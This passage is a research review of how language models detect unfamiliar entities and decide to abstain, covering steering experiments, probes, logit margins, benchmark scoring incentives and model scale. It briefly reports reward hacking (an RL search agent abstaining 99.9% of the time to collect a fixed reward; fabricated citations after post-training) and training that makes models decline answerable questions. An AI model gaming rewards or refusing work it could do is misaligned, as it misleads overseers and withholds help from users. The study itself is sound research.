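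Some correlational evidence links familiarity to abstention without steering. Among the well-known athletes, a familiarity probe gave lower scores to those the model abstained on, with an AUROC of 0.91. Within the unfamiliar groups, familiarity barely predicted abstention, even though steering also controlled abstention in those groups.

### Pushes within the natural range

Che and Li address the same problem in Gemma 2 2B. On 400 questions about unknown entities, the unknown-name feature never exceeded 31.7 without steering, but the published steering raised it to about 118. They set the feature to chosen values only at the last token of the name.

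| Unknown-name feature | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Left alone | 37.0% |
| Set to 15.5, near the top of its natural range | 38.5% |
| Set to 117.8, the published steering level | 49.0% |

The natural value had no clear effect. The extreme value added only 12 percentage points, compared with 46 when Che and Li also steered the tokens after the name. The two experiments used different samples of questions from the same pool, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the published effect comes from the later tokens. The attention route can't easily explain this, because it depends on a change at the name.

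Che and Li next copied feature values within 148 pairs of questions, each pairing a question about a known entity with one about an unknown entity. Without intervention, the model abstained on 30% of the questions about known entities and 58% of those about unknown ones. Copying the unknown-name feature's value from the unknown entity to the known one produced only 12% of this difference, and copying it the other way removed 7%. For the known-name feature, the figures were 5% and 20%. None of the four effects was clearly different from zero.

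A single feature may capture only part of the signal, so Che and Li repeated the swap with a broader direction, the difference between the average activations for known and unknown entities. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B, which abstained on 120 of 400 known entities and 299 of 400 unknown ones. Copying the unknown entities' values along this direction into the questions about known entities raised abstentions on known entities to 280. This increase of 160 is 89% of the natural difference of 179.

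| Model | Natural difference in abstention | Share produced by copying "unknown" values into known-entity questions | Share removed by copying "known" values into unknown-entity questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 28 points | 27% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 points | 89% | 7% |

These results are better evidence for claim 2 than the extreme steering, because every value came from a real question. In Llama, the "unknown" value is nearly enough to cause abstention, but removing it changes little. Other tokens or layers may carry the same information, or later parts of the model may compensate for the edit. In Gemma, removing the value has a larger effect, but supplying it produces only some of the abstention. The role of familiarity in abstention appears to differ between the two models, at least at this layer and token.

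Single features have weak effects outside Gemma too. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found a feature in Qwen3.6-27B that separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814, but steering with it did not make the model's abstentions match what it knew any better. Disabling 200 features at once had a clear effect, but it induced errors instead of improving the decision to abstain. Wrong answers about known entities rose from 62% to 77%, and correct ones fell from 8% to zero.

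### Detecting invented entities without controlling abstention

Galeone and colleagues asked the Gemma 2 2B chat model about 50 invented entities, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. They then steered in three ways with signals that distinguish the groups:

- The difference between the average activations for invented and real entities also separated them perfectly. Adding it made the model abstain less often.
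- A direction built from the model's output vocabulary promoted cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" over confident ones such as "The" and "Paris". It cut fabricated answers from about 70% to 40% and caused no abstentions on real entities.
- Amplifying a layer-22 SAE feature for unrecognised names by up to 50 times had no effect on abstention.

They compared the detecting directions with a refusal direction, which promotes words such as "cannot" over words such as "Yes". Their measure was the cosine of the angle between two directions *u* and *v*:

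cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine is 1 if two directions are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. The vocabulary-based detecting direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the refusal direction, so only 12% of a push along the first goes along the second. Across four models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, this cosine ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. The difference-of-averages direction in Gemma 2 2B had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction.

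Galeone and colleagues tested the idea that a detecting direction with a low cosine will not steer, and rejected it for three reasons. First, they could very reliably steer whether the model wrapped its output in code formatting, even though a detector for this behaviour built from activations was also almost perpendicular to the direction that controlled it. Second, many directions detect equally well. The two perfect detectors of invented entities had a cosine of just 0.11 with each other, so there is no single detecting direction to measure from. Third, whether the controlling direction also detects the behaviour depends on how the model uses it, which the angle between fixed vectors does not measure. In Llama 3.2 1B, for example, the cosine was 0.20, but the model abstained on every invented entity without any steering.

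Brzezinka's experiment gives another counterexample. The familiarity direction in Gemma-4-12B had a cosine of only −0.14 with a separate refusal direction from layer 44, yet pushing activations along it moved abstention as low as 0% and as high as 100%. The cosine is negative because the familiarity direction points towards "familiar". Later layers can convert a push along one direction into a change along another.

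The cosine may also be stable across models largely because the word lists were the same for every model. The two directions share three words. "I" is promoted in both, "The" is opposed in both, and "It" is promoted in one and opposed in the other. If the vectors for different words were equally long and otherwise unrelated, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. Real word vectors don't meet these conditions, but the calculation makes 0.12 weak evidence of a general gap between knowing and acting.

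A gap between detection and control can nevertheless arise for ordinary statistical reasons. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compare the difference of averages with directions that also account for how much activations vary within each group. Suppose that unfamiliar names raise one dimension by 10 and another by 1, and that the standard deviations within each group are 10 and 0.1. The best probe relies almost entirely on the second dimension because it is far less noisy, while the difference of averages lies mostly along the first. The cosine between the two directions is only 0.10, even though both are legitimate measures of the same contrast.

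Sadeghi and Becker found that steering for truthfulness and sentiment consistently worked better near the difference of averages than along the best probe direction. The directions best for steering and for probing were less clearly separated for "unknown", which they defined as no correct answer in six attempts. Steering towards "unknown" in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B raised abstention by 18 to 44 points on wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, but by only 2 to 5 points on wrong answers they repeated in at least four of five further samples. A direction that controls abstention on average may therefore have little effect on the most confident errors.

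### Why two studies of Gemma 2 2B disagree

Ferrando and colleagues and Galeone and colleagues steered the same chat model, but almost everything else about their experiments differed.

| | Ferrando and colleagues | Galeone and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How they built the direction | SAE feature chosen to work across four entity types | Difference of averages; contrast between opening words; SAE feature |
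| Where they read the signal | Last token of the name | Last token of the prompt for the difference of averages |
| Where they steered | Layer 15 of 26, from the end of the name to the end of the prompt | Layers 20–25 during generation for the opening-word direction; layer 22 for the SAE feature |
| Strength | 400–550, about twice the residual stream's length | 15 per layer, about 0.21 of its length, for the opening-word direction |
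| Entities | Real ones about which the model had failed every test question | Invented places, substances, treaties and people |

Steering strength could explain much of the difference in effect size. Ferrando and colleagues give an example in which a model was asked for the birthplace of the player Leo Barnhorst, whom it did not know. It answered "Berlin, Germany" without steering, still said "Germany" at a strength of 100, and abstained at 200. In this one example, the strength of 15 that Galeone and colleagues used would have been far too low at layer 15. The comparison is not exact, however, because they added their vector at six layers in succession, for a total of 90. Weak steering also can't explain why the difference of averages reduced abstention rather than leaving it unchanged.

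The steering layer is another plausible reason the SAE feature had no effect. Steering at layer 15 comes before the extraction heads in layers 18 and 20 and leaves 11 layers in which the model can turn unfamiliarity into a reply. Steering at layer 22 comes after both heads and leaves only a few layers. This difference would also explain why a direction made of opening words did better in the late layers, since that direction acts almost directly on the output.

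The result in the wrong direction most likely comes from how Galeone and colleagues built the difference of averages. Averaging itself is not the problem, because Che and Li used the same method on real entities in the same model, and both swaps moved abstention in the expected direction. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) also got the expected effect in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, where they trained one layer of a model to reproduce the effect of pushing activations along a difference of averages. The trained model attempted 30 to 40% fewer of the questions it could not answer, and its abstention on those it could answer changed little. They read the activations at the last token of the question, so reading the signal after the name is not necessarily a problem either.

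The entities are a more likely cause. Names such as "Norlandia" are easy to spot before the model has processed them. The length of the name's input vector alone, measured before the first layer, sorted 83% of the entities correctly. A difference of averages would include this contrast along with any real familiarity signal, and Galeone and colleagues suspect that it captured the structure of the prompts. They also report an attention head that separates obscure real entities from common ones, which suggests that the model responds to more than odd spelling, but this head is a different detector from the one that backfired.

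To decide between these explanations, researchers could compute two directions in Gemma 2 2B, one from the difference in average activations between known and unknown real entities and one from the difference between real and invented names. They would compute each direction at layers 15 and 22, at both the name's last token and the prompt's last token. They would then add each direction, and the original SAE feature, at matched strengths that include values the model reaches naturally, and test them all on the same new questions. If the real-versus-invented direction still reduced abstention at layer 15 while the other raised it, the choice of entities would be the cause. If both worked at layer 15 and failed at layer 22, the cause would be the layer. If neither had any effect except at strengths beyond the natural range, the disagreement would come mainly from differences in the strengths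 each team used.

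## Do other models decline by default, as Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to?

Not all models decline by default. Claim 3 is that a model abstains unless familiarity stops it. The main support for it in Claude 3.5 Haiku is that features active in almost any conversation also activate the can't-answer features. Conversational finetuning does not always produce this arrangement, since three of the four chat models that Brzezinka tested for abstention on unfamiliar names never abstained. In models that do abstain, abstention looks like a late correction to an earlier push towards answering, which is compatible with a default like Haiku's but does not establish one.

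### Abstention rates in four model families

Brzezinka asked the largest model in each family about 240 real and 80 fabricated Polish entities, sampling five answers per entity. Brzezinka counted an answer as an abstention if it contained a stock phrase from a fixed list.

| Model | Abstentions in 1,200 answers about real entities | Abstentions in 400 answers about fabricated entities |
|---|---|---|
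| Bielik-11B | 0 | 0 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 533 (44%) | 246 (62%) |

The three models that never abstained were usually wrong. Even the best of them, Bielik-11B, did not give mostly correct answers for 84% of the real entities. Yet a probe could separate real from fabricated names in all three, so their activations contained information that could have been a basis for abstaining. Brzezinka concludes that these models lack a policy for using familiarity to decide when to abstain. Such a policy would normally come from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

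Gemma-4-12B abstains far more often about people than about cities, and knowledge alone can't explain the difference. It abstained in 58% of its answers about real athletes, 64% about writers and 52% about musicians, but in only 3% about cities. Yet it was mostly right about just 13 of the 149 real entities it answered questions about, and so about at most 13 of the 60 real cities in the sample. Brzezinka describes this pattern as caution about biographies in addition to the knowledge signal.

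These counts do not show whether Gemma-4-12B abstains by default on questions about people or only when a person seems unfamiliar. Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 show no sign of abstaining by default.

But the zeros depend on the prompt. Brzezinka asked for one-sentence answers in Polish and switched off Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons in writing before it replies. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, studied the smaller Qwen3-4B in English, mostly with thinking switched on. Their questions came in pairs that differed only in whether the entity was real, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote the fictional *Starlight Reverie*. The model abstained on some of the fictional entities without steering. Asked who played Susie Trenton, a nonexistent character, in the film *When We First Met*, it reasoned that it recalled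 no such character and did not name an actor. The Qwen3 family can therefore abstain on unfamiliar names, though its largest tested model never did in Polish.

Itai and colleagues also found some overlap between abstention and refusal of harmful requests. They computed one direction from questions about fictional and real entities and another from harmful and harmless requests. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.19, well above what random directions would give. Subtracting the harmful-request direction made the model invent an answer about Susie Trenton, describing her as an actress. Gemma-4's caution about people could partly be a form of safety refusal, although nobody has tested that.

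### Measuring the preference for answering

Counting abstentions does not show how close a model came to giving the other kind of reply. Nguyen and colleagues measured this with logits, the scores a model assigns to every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. They listed 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, including "I", "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", and treated every other token as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin for an input *x* is then:

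Δ(x) = highest answering logit − highest abstaining logit

Suppose the top logits are 14.0 for "The", 13.1 for "Chess", 12.5 for "I" and 11.0 for "Unfortunately". The margin is 14.0 − 12.5 = 1.5, so the model starts to answer. "The" is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as probable as "I". If the logit for "I" were 14.8 instead, the margin would be −0.8 and the model would start to abstain. The sign of the margin matched whether the full reply answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

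Nguyen and colleagues applied this measure to ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They used 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. In the first, the unanswerable questions are about unsolved problems or future events, so they have no known answer. In the second, the passage supplied with an unanswerable question doesn't contain the answer. In the third, an unanswerable question requires several documents, one of which has been removed.

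The margin favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B. But it also favoured abstaining on about 29% of the answerable ones, so these models do not simply answer too readily. The balance shifted with the kind of question, as two of the models show:

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B: answers the unanswerable | Llama 3.1 8B: abstains on the answerable | Ministral 3 14B: answers the unanswerable | Ministral 3 14B: abstains on the answerable |
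|---|---|---|---|---|
| No known answer | 35% | 29% | 34% | 10% |
| Answer not in the passage | 26% | 34% | 52% | 5% |
| Supporting document missing | 2% | 74% | 21% | 14% |

Llama 3.1 8B is so biased towards abstaining on the third benchmark that it declines most of the questions it has the documents to answer, but it has no such bias on the first. If models have a default, it seems to depend on the kind of task as well as on the model.

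### Finding the components behind the decision

Because the residual stream is a sum, the margin is approximately the sum of the contributions from each attention head and MLP, which are positive if they favour answering and negative if they favour abstaining. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B answered a question about whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The margin was +7.94. The MLP in layer 19 alone contributed +8.27, while those in layer 21 and the last layer contributed −2.29 and −2.73. Without the layer-19 contribution, the margin would have been −0.33, and the model would have narrowly abstained.

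The model answered that data sharing and patient engagement can help. The benchmark labels the question unanswerable because it is an open research problem, but many readers would accept this answer. So the 27% probably includes some answers that are not false.

A large contribution to the sum on one question does not show which components matter across many questions. To find those, Nguyen and colleagues used a method called gating:

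1. They chose 72 to 87 candidate components in each model by comparing their contributions on answerable and unanswerable questions.
2. They gave each candidate a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They left the model's own weights unchanged and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
3. From that point they trained the gates further in two separate runs, one with added pressure to open every gate and one with added pressure to close every gate.
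4. Components that made no difference followed the pressure. If a gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, they called the component commitment-promoting. If it stayed closed despite the pressure to open, they called it abstention-promoting.

They repeated the procedure from ten random starting points and kept the components that had the same role at least eight times. These made up from 2.0% of all components in Gemma 3 12B to 11.8% in Gemma 3 4B, with a median of 5.2%. About a quarter were MLPs and the rest were attention heads.

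The labels "abstention-promoting" and "commitment-promoting" are easy to misread because they depend on how a component's contribution differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, not on whether it pushes the model towards answering. Nguyen and colleagues describe a component that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It counts as abstention-promoting even though it pushes towards answering in both cases. By the same rule, a component that adds nothing on answerable questions and −2 on unanswerable ones would count as commitment-promoting, even though a signal that a question can't be answered should behave this way.

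### An early push and a late correction

In the first 60% of layers, commitment-promoting components outnumber abstention-promoting ones by 2.7 to 1 on average, but the numbers are nearly even by the last layers. The running total of the margin is more informative, given the problem with the labels. On unanswerable questions, the contributions favoured answering until about 80% of the way through the layers, whether the model went on to answer or to abstain. When it abstained, the total then fell sharply below zero. When it answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through, and the drop that followed was not enough to reverse it.

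Nguyen and colleagues also removed each group of components and counted how many held-out questions changed sides. These are averages over the ten models:

| Components removed | Abstention became an answer | Answer became an abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention-promoting | 17.1% of questions | 7.8% |
| Commitment-promoting | 31.7% | 3.4% |

The second row seems backwards, since removing components that supposedly promote answers produced more answers. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Removing them lowered the margin's AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for random sets of the same size. The labelling rule suggests, more specifically, that some of these components may work by pushing the model to abstain on unanswerable questions.

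The results in the first row vary more across models than the average suggests. Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4 mini account for more than half of the switches to answering, and in four of the ten models, removing the abstention-promoting components caused more switches to abstention.

Amplification gave clearer results. Multiplying the output of the commitment-promoting components by up to three cut mistaken abstentions from 32% of answerable questions to 21%, and raised mistaken answers from 30% of unanswerable questions to 42%. Amplifying the abstention-promoting components instead cut mistaken answers from 30% to 20% and raised mistaken abstentions from 32% to 42%.

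Amplifying the commitment-promoting components to between 10 and 1,000 times their normal output almost eliminated mistaken abstentions. Amplifying the abstention-promoting components over the same range left most mistaken answers in place, and Nguyen and colleagues infer that these components cannot guarantee abstention on their own.

Damage to the model could produce the same asymmetry, though. Only 17 tokens count as abstaining, so a model too disrupted to produce sensible text will nearly always appear to answer. In Qwen 3.5 4B, tripling the strength of the components that promote abstention reduced mistaken answers from 38% to 15%, but a tenfold increase brought them back to 37%, probably because it also broke something else. The moderate settings are better evidence, and they suggest that the late correction can stop an answer but is often too weak to do so at its normal strength.

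### Is this at odds with Haiku's default?

The two findings are compatible. Haiku also has a tendency to answer, which its can't-answer features outweigh when the name is Michael Batkin. Those features can be on by default and still take effect late.

The late correction may also have an earlier cause. Nguyen and colleagues count only what each component adds directly to the final logits, so if a middle-layer feature produces an abstention by activating a component near the output, their method attributes the effect to the later component. Itai and colleagues found that steering changed abstention most around layers 17 to 20 of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers. In Gemma-4-12B, a familiarity direction at layer 30 controlled abstention, but Brzezinka's predictions of which unfamiliar athletes the model would abstain on were most accurate when made from layers 42 to 47. In these models, the last layers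 may be converting a decision that began in earlier layers into output.

The questions also limit the comparison. A question about an unsolved problem or a supplied passage may mention only familiar names. In the Haiku account, known-entity features could then inhibit the can't-answer features even though the question has no answer, so we should expect some mistaken answers. But when a model correctly abstains on such a question, something other than an unfamiliar name must have caused it. The results therefore don't replicate Haiku's default or count against it.

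Questions about unfamiliar names would not have revealed a model's default either, since a model that answers by default could also abstain on them. The removal experiments are weak evidence that models answer by default, because after losing components, models answered more often than they abstained. But the 17-token rule would also count a model as answering if the removal had merely damaged it.

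### Why training may leave a familiarity signal unused

A model can benefit from knowing that a name is unfamiliar only if abstaining is sometimes the better choice. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that abstaining is never better under the usual scoring. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, while an abstention scores zero. Even a 2% chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile, so a familiarity signal has no bearing on whether to answer.

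A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, the expected score of a guess is:

p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero only when p > L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With penalties of 3 and 9, the thresholds are 75% and 90%. Under this scoring, a signal that predicts whether the model knows the answer helps its score.

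Kalai and colleagues argue that even if developers don't train directly on benchmark scores, they use them to choose data, algorithms and models, which has a similar effect. They found that the vast majority of ten widely used benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

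They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. In GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but also lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%. Accuracy fell in the other three models too, so a developer who looked only at that figure would reject the method. When the question stated how errors would be scored, the method improved the score at every penalty, including zero. (At zero, where abstaining is never worthwhile, the model chose the better of its two answers instead.)

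This experiment shows how scoring can make a useful method look bad, but not that a model trained under a different scoring rule would start to use its familiarity signal. It also does not explain why Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 never abstained in Brzezinka's test. Their developers may have optimised for accuracy or included few examples of abstention in the finetuning data. Training on human preferences may also be a cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and that reward models learn this bias from them.

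Telling a model about the incentive is not enough either. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the argument altogether. It argues that a language model is always generating text, so it can only guess, and that incentives affect the style of the output but not the need to produce it. This objection is weak against the narrower claim here, because "I don't know" is also generated text, and training can make it more or less likely after an unfamiliar name. Gemma-4's different treatment of people and cities shows that a model can produce such replies selectively.

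A more serious difficulty is isolating the effect of incentives. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared open models before and after post-training and found that the rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. This is consistent with training that rewards answers for looking well supported. But the increase was not concentrated where the incentive explanation predicted, and Naboulsi acknowledges that plain instruction-following could explain it. To prove that the reward is responsible, researchers would have to change it during training.

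### What abstention training changes

Developers can train a model to abstain, but a model that abstains more often does not necessarily make better use of what it knows. *DeclineCraft* (2026) compared two models before and after finetuning with the Trust-Align method, on questions that combine retrieved documents with the model's own knowledge.

| Model | Correct abstentions before → after | Overall accuracy before → after | Accuracy on attempted questions before → after |
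|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align 3B | 36% → 89% | 49% → 23% | 50% → 52% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 57% → 90% | 58% → 25% | 61% → 57% |

After training, both models attempted fewer than 44% of the answerable questions. Their accuracy on the ones they did attempt barely changed, though it should have risen if they had mainly declined questions they would have got wrong. The training seems to have made them more reluctant to answer in general, rather than better at declining when they lack the knowledge.

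Rewards can fail in the same way. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained search agents, models that look up information before answering. Finetuning on examples of abstention left the abstention rate at about 10 to 13%. In reinforcement learning from scratch, a fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining led the agent to abstain 99.9% of the time. If a correct answer earns one point, abstaining earns more on average whenever the chance of success is below 5%, which may describe most questions early in training. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) avoids this shortcut by rewarding abstention only on problems known to be unanswerable.

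There is less evidence about what happens inside the model. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) attributes some abstention to an override in the later layers that is strengthened by instruction tuning and activated by an "Unknown" option in the prompt. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Triangular" changed how often models chose that option by at most 6.2 percentage points. When the researchers removed the option, the models answered 52.5 to 83.4% of the affected questions correctly. Training had therefore strengthened a tendency to abstain that depends on the format of the question, even when the model can work out the answer.

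More encouragingly, Yang and colleagues' CASAL method made a model abstain more selectively. It trained one layer to imitate steering, so the training target linked abstention to knowledge. Brzezinka suggests trying activation-level changes or abstention tuning on the models that never abstained, but has not yet tested whether either would lead them to use the familiarity information they already have.

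## How do familiarity and abstention change with model size?

Recognition of familiar entities, accuracy and abstention do not improve together as language models get larger. In one family of Polish models, activations already distinguished familiar entities from unfamiliar ones almost perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy rose steeply with size, but the models almost never abstained when they lacked the answer. Benchmarks of other families suggest that abstention depends more on how developers train a model than on its size.

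### Four sizes of Bielik

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka compared Bielik models with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. Unlike the others, the 7B model is a cut-down version of a larger Bielik model, trained to imitate the original. The questions covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 real but obscure and 42 invented entities of each type. Every question asked for a one-sentence answer in Polish.

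Brzezinka also sampled five answers to each question about athletes and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the answers about famous athletes. Under the strict standard, all five answers had to be factually correct. The lenient standard allowed omissions and answers cut off at the 64-token limit, but still counted invented major achievements as errors.

| Athletes | 1.5B | 4.5B | 7B | 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
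| Probe AUROC, famous vs invented | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.997 |
| Famous athletes with five correct answers, strict (of 42) | 0 | 2 | 10 | 19 |
| Famous athletes with five correct answers, lenient (of 42) | 6 | 16 | 24 | 33 |
| Abstentions (of 630 answers) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The activations of the smallest model separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, yet none of its answers about famous athletes met the strict standard. The small models mostly identified the person correctly and then added false achievements, such as a world championship title for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. The strict scoring is somewhat too harsh, because the judge could mark down an answer for breaking off early, but the lenient counts rise just as steadily with model size. Both sets of counts depend on one judge, and Brzezinka has not yet repeated the scoring with a model from another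 company.

The title invented for Lewandowski looks like a case of claim 4, in which the name is familiar and the fact is missing. But the Bielik models also wrote confident biographies of people who do not exist. Two thirds of the 2,520 answers concerned obscure or invented athletes, and the models abstained in only two of those. As in Brzezinka's larger test, Bielik did not abstain by default, so there was no default for a familiar name to switch off.

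Asking for a single sentence may have discouraged abstention but did not prevent it, since Gemma-4-12B often abstained when Brzezinka gave it the same questions.

### Concentrated and spread-out activity

Brzezinka also read familiarity without training a probe, by measuring how concentrated the activity of a layer's MLP neurons was. If *a*ᵢ is the activation of neuron *i*, that neuron's share of the total squared activity is:

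pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ²

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) adds up the squares of these shares:

IPR = Σᵢ pᵢ²

The ratio would be 1 if one neuron accounted for all the activity, and 1,000 × 0.001² = 0.001 if 1,000 neurons shared it equally. Familiar names produced more concentrated activity. A second measure, the entropy of the same shares, captures much the same property. Across all four entity types and model sizes, the better of the two measures separated famous from invented entities with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, compared with 0.99 to 1.00 for the probes.

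Picking the best layer and measure after seeing the results inflates such scores. Brzezinka estimated the inflation by shuffling the labels thousands of times and repeating the selection each time. For athletes, 95% of the shuffled runs scored below about 0.70 to 0.74, depending on the model and method. When Brzezinka chose the layer and measure on half of the athletes and tested them on the other half, the average scores were 0.93 to 0.97. The selection therefore explains little of the result.

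Odd-looking names explain more of the separation, but not most of it. The concentration measures separated obscure real athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82, although the models should know next to nothing about either group. Among real athletes, the measures separated famous from obscure ones with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00. Name length alone gave an AUROC of 0.69 on this second comparison in the two smaller models and was close to chance in the two larger ones.

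### Why the scores cannot show growth

AUROC depends on the order of the scores, not the distance between them. If every invented name has a familiarity score of 1, the AUROC is 1.0 whether the famous names all score 5 or all score 50. Once a small model scores nearly every famous name above nearly every invented one, a larger model's AUROC cannot be visibly higher. Brzezinka therefore concludes only that the signal is at its ceiling on this contrast, and that familiarity itself may still grow with scale.

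In Gemma-4, the concentration measures' average score on famous versus invented entities had room to rise, and it went from 0.83 in the smaller E4B model to 0.91 in the 12B model. The signal was weakest for athletes and musicians, many of whom are famous mainly in Poland. Under the strict standard, E4B gave correct answers for only three of the 42 famous athletes, and the 12B model for seven. Some of the rise may therefore have occurred because the larger model had learned about more of these people, rather than because it was better at registering familiarity. On famous versus obscure real entities, the probes averaged 0.94 at both sizes.

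A harder test would use entities at every level of fame, so that a larger model could recognise names that a smaller one missed. Even then, the recognition signal might not follow fame closely, since Qwen3's scores were nearly flat across popularity levels.

### One signal for athletes, cities, writers and musicians?

If a probe detects familiarity in general, it should also work on types of entity it wasn't trained on. In the Bielik models, probes that Brzezinka trained on one type and tested on another had average AUROCs of 0.987, 0.959, 0.919 and 0.931, in order of model size. Among the three types of people, every model averaged at least 0.985. The poor results all involved cities. Probes trained on cities scored only 0.637 on athletes in the 7B model and 0.652 on musicians in the 11B model.

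Cities were also the only type whose question was worded differently, because the Polish question is "what is" for a city and "who is" for a person. When Brzezinka asked "What do you know about X?" for both cities and writers, probes trained on writers scored at least 0.999 on cities at every size. The difference in wording had therefore caused the failure from writers to cities.

In the opposite direction, transfer got worse with model size. Probes trained on cities and tested on writers scored 0.978 in the 1.5B model, 0.918 in the 4.5B, 0.825 in the 7B and 0.816 in the 11B. Brzezinka suggests, but has not tested, that the models cluster cities more tightly, so a boundary that fits cities does not carry over well. These results do not suggest that familiarity becomes more uniform across entity types as models grow.

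### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

Errors about names the model recognises are the important ones for the entity-recognition explanation, so Brzezinka checked whether activations could distinguish famous athletes a model answered correctly about from those it got wrong. The best result with enough cases in both groups came from the 11B model, where a probe reached an AUROC of 0.929 on 33 athletes with correct answers and nine with wrong ones. By the same standard, the probe scored 0.706 in the 7B model, below the 0.819 from a run with shuffled labels. In the 1.5B model's most evenly balanced comparison, the probe scored 0.584, also below the shuffled run.

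Each comparison includes at most 42 athletes, too few for these results to establish or rule out a correctness signal. The concentration measures did no better overall, and in the 11B model they performed about as well as the model's uncertainty over its first token. A reading that almost perfectly identifies invented athletes is therefore little help in spotting false claims about real ones, such as an invented title for Lewandowski.

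Comparing several answers may work better. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how much they disagree. It predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger Bielik models. But Brzezinka calculated this across all 126 athletes, including obscure and invented ones, so the method could score well partly by separating those from the famous athletes. It may also be less useful in larger models. Average disagreement about famous athletes fell from 0.91 in the 1.5B model to 0.26 in the 11B, and the method can miss a false detail that a model repeats in every answer.

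### Does a larger model abstain more reliably?

The only two abstentions in the Bielik family came from its largest model. In Gemma-4, there was no athlete for whom the small model abstained in all five answers, while the 12B model did so for 59 of 126 athletes. Two sizes of one family are not enough to attribute the Gemma-4 difference to scale, since Google may also have trained the two models differently after pretraining.

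Early work gave some reason to expect improvement with size. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, asked models for the probability that an answer was correct. According to the summary of that result in *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), these probabilities become better calibrated as models grow, given the right prompt. Abstaining without being asked is different, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that model size had almost no effect on it.

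AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. These are questions that have no known answer, contain a false premise, concern recent events, call for an opinion or lack necessary information. In one example, the model has to say how much of a drug to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, but the dog's weight is missing. The main measure is recall, the share of such questions on which the model abstains. Requesting clarification or warning about a false premise also counts as abstaining, so the term is broader here than declining for lack of knowledge.

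Kirichenko and colleagues found that average abstention recall barely changed across Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. More accurate models also did not reliably abstain more. Accuracy and abstention rose together on maths problems with missing information, but the more accurate models tended to abstain less on questions about events after the training cutoff.

*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), a follow-up on models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, found a similar pattern. F1 scores on AbstentionBench, which also penalise unnecessary abstentions, changed by only a few points over this range, whichever training method the researchers used. Training the models to distinguish better reasoning from worse added 4 to 7 points over standard training at each size. The flat trend may be misleading because, according to the paper, the benchmark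 puts several kinds of abstention under one yes-or-no label, which can hide differences between models.

Nguyen and colleagues found that, within a model family, a larger model's initial leaning towards answering or abstaining usually separates answerable from unanswerable questions better than a smaller model's. The model's information about which questions are answerable may therefore improve with size even where its rate of abstention does not.

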